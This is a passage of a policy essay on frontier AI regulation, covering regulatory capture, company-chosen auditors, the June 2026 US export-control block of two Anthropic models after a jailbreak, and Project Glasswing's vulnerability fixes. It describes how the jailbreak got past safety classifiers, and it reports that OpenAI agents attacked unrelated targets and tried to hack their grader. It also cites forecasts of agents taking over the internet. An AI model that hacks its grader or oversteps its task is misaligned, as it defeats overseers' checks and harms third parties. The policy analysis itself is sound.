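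Birhane and colleagues also describe a case specific enough to apply the three-part test to. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Companies took part in the drafting, and each draft was weaker than the last until protections for human rights became optional.

The AI Act can serve as the standard for the public interest, since its stated purpose includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Making protections for those rights optional arguably departed from that purpose in a way that suited developers. The cause of the change is much less certain. Companies lobbied for a lighter code, but the president of the European Commission and some national governments were also calling for deregulation. To separate these influences, a researcher could compare the changes in each draft with the companies'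 written requests and ask the drafters why they made each change.

The industry did not get everything it wanted, either. The final code of July 2025 included detailed safety duties for the most capable models, and Meta refused to sign it. The evidence is consistent with weak corrosive capture but does not prove it, and is hard to reconcile with strong capture.

### Sacks against Amodei

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and for federal regulation. A second essay, published on 30 November, proposed legislation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

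Sacks had already answered the first essay. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted product liability, not an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. Sacks said the companies could slow down if they wished but should not ask for anything in return. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, approvingly summarises his argument that nobody needs Washington's permission to slow down. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

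People who want regulation have also been suspicious of Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

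Supporters of the plan reply that it would bind the leading companies most, including Anthropic. They also make a good case that if a worried company slowed down alone, it would lose customers to its rivals, who would build the dangerous model anyway. A law could slow down all the companies in its jurisdiction at once.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks's charge is premature because Congress has not enacted the plan, so policy has not shifted. At most, Amodei is attempting capture, and whether he is depends on what the plan would do and why Anthropic supports it.

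If a company asks for a rule that would hurt it, that is some evidence of its motive, but the evidence can be ambiguous. A compulsory delay before releasing a stronger model hurts the company that has one ready, which suggests that a leading company that asks for the delay is sincere. But a delay that applied to everyone could also preserve that company's lead. Legislators would need to know whether competitors could keep catching up during the delay, and whether the same rules would apply to a small company with a much weaker model.

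Comparing what a company says in public with what it asks for in private would be more revealing. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private meetings. If Anthropic published the amendments it requests from legislators, outsiders could compare them with its public statements. They could also watch whether Anthropic still supports the plan after a rival overtakes the company.

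Voluntary adoption is another useful sign. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei highlighted the parts of the plan that Anthropic had already adopted. Adoption counts for more if the measures are expensive and outsiders can verify them. But a company may also want the law to require what it already does, because then only its competitors have to spend money on changing.

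A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. A carmaker with the safest cars gains from strict crash tests, and so do passengers. Legislators should ask whether they would want the same rule if a different company had proposed it, and remove any part that mainly handicaps competitors. They should judge critics' objections the same way. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors who accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests, and many AI investors would profit from no approval regime.

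### Auditors whom the companies choose

An agency could rely less on developers if outside experts checked their claims. But if companies choose and pay those experts, the conflict of interest moves from the regulator to the auditor. The best evidence on this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private firms of their choice to carry out environmental audits.

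*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

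Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements.

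American AI policy now resembles the old Gujarat system in that companies are to hire their own auditors. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

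These auditors need not be as unreliable as Gujarat's. A well-known firm has a reputation to lose, and a bad audit of a frontier model would attract far more attention than a false smoke reading. But anyone with the right instrument can repeat a smoke reading, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations can evaluate frontier models. A central fund would be easier to set up, and a government laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests, much as *Certified Safe* proposes.

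Auditors also need a company's cooperation to see anything important, so payment is only part of the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developer did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, METR tentatively agreed. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

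METR based part of its judgement on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review is good evidence that outside evaluators can be critical of a company that gives them access. It also shows how much the public depends on these evaluators, since nobody without their access could have reached that conclusion from the published report. A company that disliked the result could refuse access next time unless the law required the company to grant it.

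Evaluators also rely on a company's employees. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

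Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules that OpenAI says the researchers broke. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a person who talks to an evaluator can still mishandle them. But the three researchers say they fear that messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement on safety inside the company. If employees elsewhere also become reluctant to speak, evaluators will hear less about problems missing from official documents. A law could specify in advance what staff may tell an accredited evaluator, and let someone other than the employer decide whether they broke those limits.

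## What happened when the United States blocked two models in June 2026?

The United States has no licensing law for frontier models, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department forced two of them off the market in one evening. Officials improvised the block using export law, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. They lifted the block 18 days later.

### From a voluntary review to a worldwide withdrawal

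Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

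Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. That wording applies only to the voluntary framework, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

On 9 June, before the framework existed, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then reported a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

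At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including its American customers.

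Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 on 26 June. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

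### A request to OpenAI and an unpublished framework

In the same weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June by releasing a preview to about 20 organisations, a figure from the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making such a process "the long-term default".

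After more government testing, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the company permission. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

The official was right that no licensing statute applied. But S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing that month that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. A company that had watched Anthropic lose two products overnight had good reason to treat government requests as mandatory. Critics call this de facto licensing, because companies need approval in practice though no law requires it.

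The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either term, Axios reported. One person told Axios that the government's definition of a new frontier model amounted to "you know what I mean". Officials did not let companies photograph the final document, so in September the companies were still working largely from memory.

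### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the export-control bureau uses to tell one company privately that certain exports now need a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a new regulation. The bureau had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

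In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might be controlling.

- The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Customers never receive them, however, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees at Anthropic but not ordinary users.
- Some outputs might count too. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those outputs.
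- Access to the running model is the poorest fit. A user in Canada who sends a question to a server in the United States receives an answer, but no copy of the model.

The export-control bureau had itself taken the narrower view of remote access. Mayer Brown cites three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill suggests that legislators saw a gap in the bureau's authority, but it does not settle whether there was one, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

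The letter's geographical reach is also hard to justify, because the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued because it had employees in Canada.

On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. Kessler later said at the hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The 2018 Act let officials act within days without publishing a standard, giving reasons or hearing from the company first.

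### A cyber weapon or a few minor bugs

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who later called Amodei's legislative plan regulatory capture, gave the government's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said a partner that both sides trusted had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials "reluctantly" issued the order.

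Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. In later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

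On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case. It named the models it tested, so other researchers could check much of its comparison if they had Amazon's report. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, had read a copy of Amazon's findings and thought they concerned defensive work. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 security executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic, though this is weaker evidence because many of them had probably not seen Amazon's report.

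Kessler told the House that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and some of that evaluation may be classified. The two accounts also partly concern different things, since Anthropic described what the jailbreak had produced and Sacks was worried about what it might lead to. If officials believed a small gap in the safeguards was the first sign of a larger one, they could have acted in good faith even if every flaw in Amazon's report was trivial.

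### What the safeguards were holding back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only Anthropic's safeguards kept the public from using what the company called the best hacking ability of any model. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. It also monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

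Anthropic did not expect its classifiers to stop everything. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak would first unlock requests in this safety margin rather than dangerous abilities. Anthropic judged that the Amazon technique fell within that margin. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities at once, would have been far more serious, but no tester had found one.

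The order would therefore have protected the public from a serious bypass if a universal jailbreak had existed. If Anthropic was right about the actual jailbreak, the order withheld almost nothing that an attacker could not get elsewhere. Officials had no agreed scale for telling these situations apart. Anthropic has since proposed one with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, this jailbreak would score low on the first. Developers should not be the only ones scoring their own models, but even a rough scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about.

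### Blocking one company

Rivals usually need months to catch up, so diffusion did not necessarily defeat the order in three weeks. But other models with some of the same abilities were already available.

| Model | What the US government did | Who could use it in late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign access, 12 to 30 June | No customers until 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Required a licence for foreign access from 12 June | More than 100 US institutions from 26 June |
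| GPT-5.5 | Nothing comparable | The public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asked for a limited preview | About 20 organisations from 26 June |
| GLM-5.2 | Nothing comparable | Anyone who downloaded the weights |

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies as entities, recalls in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Sacks had earlier argued GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. If Sacks was right, blocking Anthropic alone could not have kept the ability from attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol was then competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while using only about a third as many output tokens. But it was released only in a limited preview, so by the end of June the government was restraining both leading American companies.

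China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, present the release as a response to American policy. The order may have influenced the marketing, but Z.ai could not have built the model overnight. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, notes that GLM-5.2 could find many of the same flaws as Mythos, but there was no sign it could combine them into a complete attack on its own, as Mythos could. Blocking Mythos 5 therefore withheld an ability that GLM-5.2 had not shown, though this matters less for Fable 5 if its safeguards already blocked that ability.

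The order also cut off defenders' access to the models. Early in June, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Kahn reports that more American companies began talking about open-source models afterwards. An order like this cannot withdraw those models from companies that switch to them.

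### A gate that runs on political favour

The evidence for capture by industry is weak here. Amazon, which develops its own models, supplied the report that led to the order. But it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. The August framework is a more likely case of capture, since three large companies commented on a draft that many smaller ones never saw.

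Critics of the June order also feared that politicians could use the gate to reward friends and punish enemies. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by designating it a supply chain risk and barring defence contractors from doing business with it. The judge called the record behind those actions "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

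Ball thinks that Anthropic should have seen the danger. It was formally free to release Fable 5, but in practice a company in a bitter dispute with the government needed explicit approval. Ball accepts that frontier AI will be political, but objects that officials with little time and strong feelings about a company had to make a technical judgement about a jailbreak. By contrast, the FDA must explain a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball does not ask for an FDA for AI, but does want Congress to pass a law that constrains the government as well as the industry.

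Rozenshtein, by contrast, calls the legal authority plausible but criticises how the government used it. The letter set no standard, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Rozenshtein adds that Amodei had asked, days earlier, for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government then used such a power against Anthropic without that protection.

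The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical ways a president could use this power in secret. The government might give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. It might approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a competitor's, or demand changes to what a model tells its users. The Center grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, or something another administration would have done.

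Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials were retaliating against Anthropic. Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI only a request, which looks like favouritism, but Anthropic had already released its models and, if Sacks is right, had refused to fix the problem. Officials also restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which makes a pure vendetta less likely. Ball, quoted by Steptoe, could not decide between "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". A government that publishes no standard will find it very hard to disprove a charge of retaliation, even when it has acted honestly.

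### The case that the order worked

Supporters of the order can point to quick results. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and set aside computing power for the government's research. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, cited the speed of these steps as a success.

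Anthropic hosted both models, so it could withdraw them within hours. This may be the fastest that a regulatory block has ever taken effect. Legislators who want an emergency power over hosted models now have evidence that a company will comply.

The improvement in safety is harder to judge. Blocking 99% of attempts with one technique does little against a different technique, and Anthropic says the new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. It describes its promises to the government as a mix of existing cooperation and new proposals. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic had refused to act until the order came. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence before the order. If so, giving it a copy of the report and a few days to respond might have produced the same classifier without a worldwide shutdown. The House members asked how much time the company had been given,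 and the answer is probably the most useful fact still missing from the public record.

### How one failure fed another

A partial bypass set off the crisis, but the spread of similar abilities made it much harder to resolve. Other companies' models could find the same flaws, so officials had to explain why they had blocked only Anthropic's. They had no published standard to cite, which made the political explanation more plausible.

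Such suspicion could make future bypasses harder to catch. A voluntary framework depends on companies telling the government about weaknesses early, and a company that expects hostile treatment has a reason to say less. Outside researchers may also hesitate to report a small jailbreak if the result could be a global shutdown. Customers who no longer trust that they will keep access to American models have a reason to choose open-weight ones, which the August framework does not cover.

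One episode cannot show how often any of this would happen. Nobody can tell whether an attacker would have used the jailbreak if the order had not been issued. The absence of a known attack could mean that the order prevented one or that there was none to prevent. The case is also a poor test of licensing as its advocates proposed it. *Certified Safe* would have required tests against written requirements before release, whereas Lutnick acted after release, under a law that Congress had not written for this purpose. The problems in June are therefore strong evidence against improvising controls in an emergency, but much weaker evidence against establishing them by statute.

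## When is a single gate still worth having?

A gate can be useful even if it works only temporarily. Its defenders can accept that some developers will bypass it and that rivals will catch up within months, and still argue that those months are worth having.

The formula for many holders supports them, at least in the short run. Suppose again that each holder of a dangerous capability has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, and that publishing a model's weights raises the number of holders from five to 100. If publication comes at the start of the year, the probability of misuse during that year is 63%. If a gate delays publication by six months, the probability is

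P = 1 − 0.99^(5 × ½ + 100 × ½) = 1 − 0.99^52.5 ≈ 41%

Over five years, however, the same delay lowers the probability only from 99.3% to 98.9%. A delay mostly postpones the harm unless somebody uses the time to make misuse harder or less damaging.

### A danger that starts inside the laboratory

A single gate is best suited to the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it. This can happen while the developer is still training or testing the model, without any theft, smuggling or criminal use. The most capable models will probably pose this risk first, so a gate at the handful of companies that build them would initially cover almost everyone who could cause it.

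In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the July break-in at Hugging Face as a warning to every frontier company. OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by someone who sells such systems, and the July incident did little damage. But a developer would need safeguards in place before such a model existed, which is a good reason to check models before and during training.

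Amodei also answers the old objection that nobody knew what to do with the extra time a slowdown would provide. He thinks this was fair in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly, and he believes even one or two more years of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

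Diffusion limits this argument too. If AI systems at a certain level of capability are hard to control, many less careful developers will be able to build them a few years after the first company does. The gate helps only if the first developers find reliable methods of control in the meantime and the later ones adopt them. This is fairly plausible, because a published safety method is as easy to copy as a published model, and most developers do not want a system that does not follow their instructions.

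### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law with five elements.

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
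3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve later models until a waiting period had passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen it.
5. The law would pace the whole industry by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

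The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then help build the next. Companies have used AI for minor parts of this work for years. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, where models design their successors without human involvement or understanding.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time a required wait would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to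 a model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. If it continued, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for office work.

Lifland supports the waiting period and the power to block, but thinks development would have to slow for many years to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants a pause followed by a serious effort to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Both agree that a domestic gate can give researchers some months, but they disagree about how many months the researchers need.

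According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei would combine the gate with controls on chip exports to China, blocks on Chinese access to remote data centres, stronger protection of model weights and action against distillation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. Those provisions matter if the agency fails, or if critics are right that the plan amounts to regulatory capture.

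Amodei also wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking a model, a process Anthropic did not get in June. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather leave those calls to the government than to the companies. The plan may not become law soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

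### Keeping AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the best-known case for AI nonproliferation. They want to keep dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain each other in a different way, by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. Their nonproliferation policy has three parts:

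- Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers. Officials would monitor shipments and inventories, chips would carry features that report their location, and inspectors would verify that owners had really retired old ones.
- Information security means protecting model weights and sensitive research from thieves and disloyal staff.
- AI security means building models that detect and refuse malicious requests, much as companies that make synthetic DNA refuse orders for known pathogens.

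Hendrycks and colleagues say that several lines of defence are necessary, so they are not proposing a single gate either. But all three parts aim to keep the capability away from the wrong people, and none helps a hospital or a power company once those people have it.

Toner thinks this aim is wrong for misuse. She accepts most of the reasoning behind it, including that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that somebody will attempt them. But she objects to keeping the capability scarce indefinitely as it gets cheaper, because she expects that to be ineffective and to damage freedom.

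She favours limited delay because it lengthens the adaptation buffer, the period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Companies already provide some delay when they keep their best models private. Forecasting can also lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier. For example, developers test how much a model helps people make biological weapons, and a worrying result gives health officials a reason to improve disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment before the capability spreads.

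Toner exempts loss of control from her argument. She is much less confident that adaptation would work there, because societies have long experience of adapting to tools that help criminals but none of living with machines more capable than people. She also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation are mainly worried about AI takeover and really want a year or two of delay, which would make their views closer to hers than their rhetoric suggests.

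### How much can defenders repair in time?

The value of a buffer depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that repairs to vulnerable systems take τ months on average and finish at a constant rate, so that each unfinished repair has the same chance of being completed in any given month. After t months, the share completed is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

If repairs take six months on average, defenders complete 49% of them within a four-month lag and 69% within a seven-month lag. These lags are close to the ends of AISI's range for hacking ability.

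An extra three months would therefore protect about a fifth of the systems, which is a substantial gain from a gate that everyone expects to fail. But each added month of lag helps less, with 15% of the repairs completed in the first month and only 5% in the eighth. Speeding up the repairs can do more than lengthening the lag. If the average repair took three months instead of six, defenders would complete 74% of the repairs within a four-month lag, more than they would in seven months at the slower pace.

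The formula is optimistic because it assumes that each repair takes the same time however many others are waiting. If the same few engineers have to do them all, a larger backlog takes longer to clear. Some owners will also never repair their systems.

### Seven months of Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders use a delay well. It gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic described one flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites and host a convincing copy of a bank's site. Anthropic says developers have since patched it.

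Outsiders can measure only the part of the project in which Anthropic itself finds flaws in open-source software and reports them to its maintainers. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, analysed Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

| Status in the ledger | Flaws |
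|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total in the ledger | 7,349 |

Anthropic had claimed 37,966 findings, most of them not yet in the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure". The ledger listed 202 fixes on 8 September, around the time GLM-5.3 ended the exclusivity of Mythos-like abilities, and only 15 more were added in the next eight weeks. If repairs took six months on average, about a quarter of the roughly 2,300 flaws still open in September would have been fixed in those eight weeks.

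The ledger undercounts fixes, though. Anthropic (2026) reports that maintainers have patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it has disclosed to them, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 629 include any flaw for which the maintainers have published a fix, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. It adds that these figures leave out the repairs Microsoft, Cisco and other partners make to their own software. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critique with an advertisement. Many of the reports were also only weeks old. Even so, tripling the 15 recent fixes to allow for the undercount would give only 2% of the open flaws, far below a quarter.

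Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that, for lack of people, it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, and Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that had asked for everything. This leaves maintainers short of people to check reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

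Checking findings more carefully before reporting them probably helps. KIberblick runs its own much smaller AI search, verifies every finding first, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. But the company is describing its own product, and 120 reports are far easier to check than 38,000.

Anthropic used to give maintainers 90 days before it could publish a flaw. It has since cut this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). A deadline may make maintainers work faster, and attackers with their own models may find the same flaws anyway. But at the six-month pace, maintainers would finish only 15% of repairs in 30 days, so the new policy is safe only if they fix serious flaws much faster than that.

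Attackers seem to have ignored most of these flaws. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in this year's public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws across all software, the same share of Anthropic's 442 would be about six. The difference between two and six could be chance, or defenders may have fixed these flaws first, which was the purpose of the project. Even if the share exploited stayed low, attackers would be using twice as many flaws as before if AI doubled the number found and the share didn't change.

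The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders time, but the open-source projects had too few people to use it fully. Paying more maintainers would have cost little compared with training a frontier model. Without more maintainers, a longer restriction would have produced more reports but few additional repairs.

### Uranium and encryption

Governments have tried to keep other dangerous technologies scarce, with very different results. Nuclear controls have held fairly well. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in the enriched material as roughly enough for one weapon. Making either material takes large plants that are hard to hide. The system is expensive because inspectors must visit plants, weigh material and maintain seals and cameras for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues add that governments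 measure shipments before and after transit and share information about suspicious orders.

These controls have also failed at times. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold stolen centrifuge technology to several countries, including Libya. But Libya still had to build and run an enrichment plant to make the material for a bomb, and it gave up the programme in 2003 without building one. Eight decades after the first nuclear test, nine countries have nuclear weapons.

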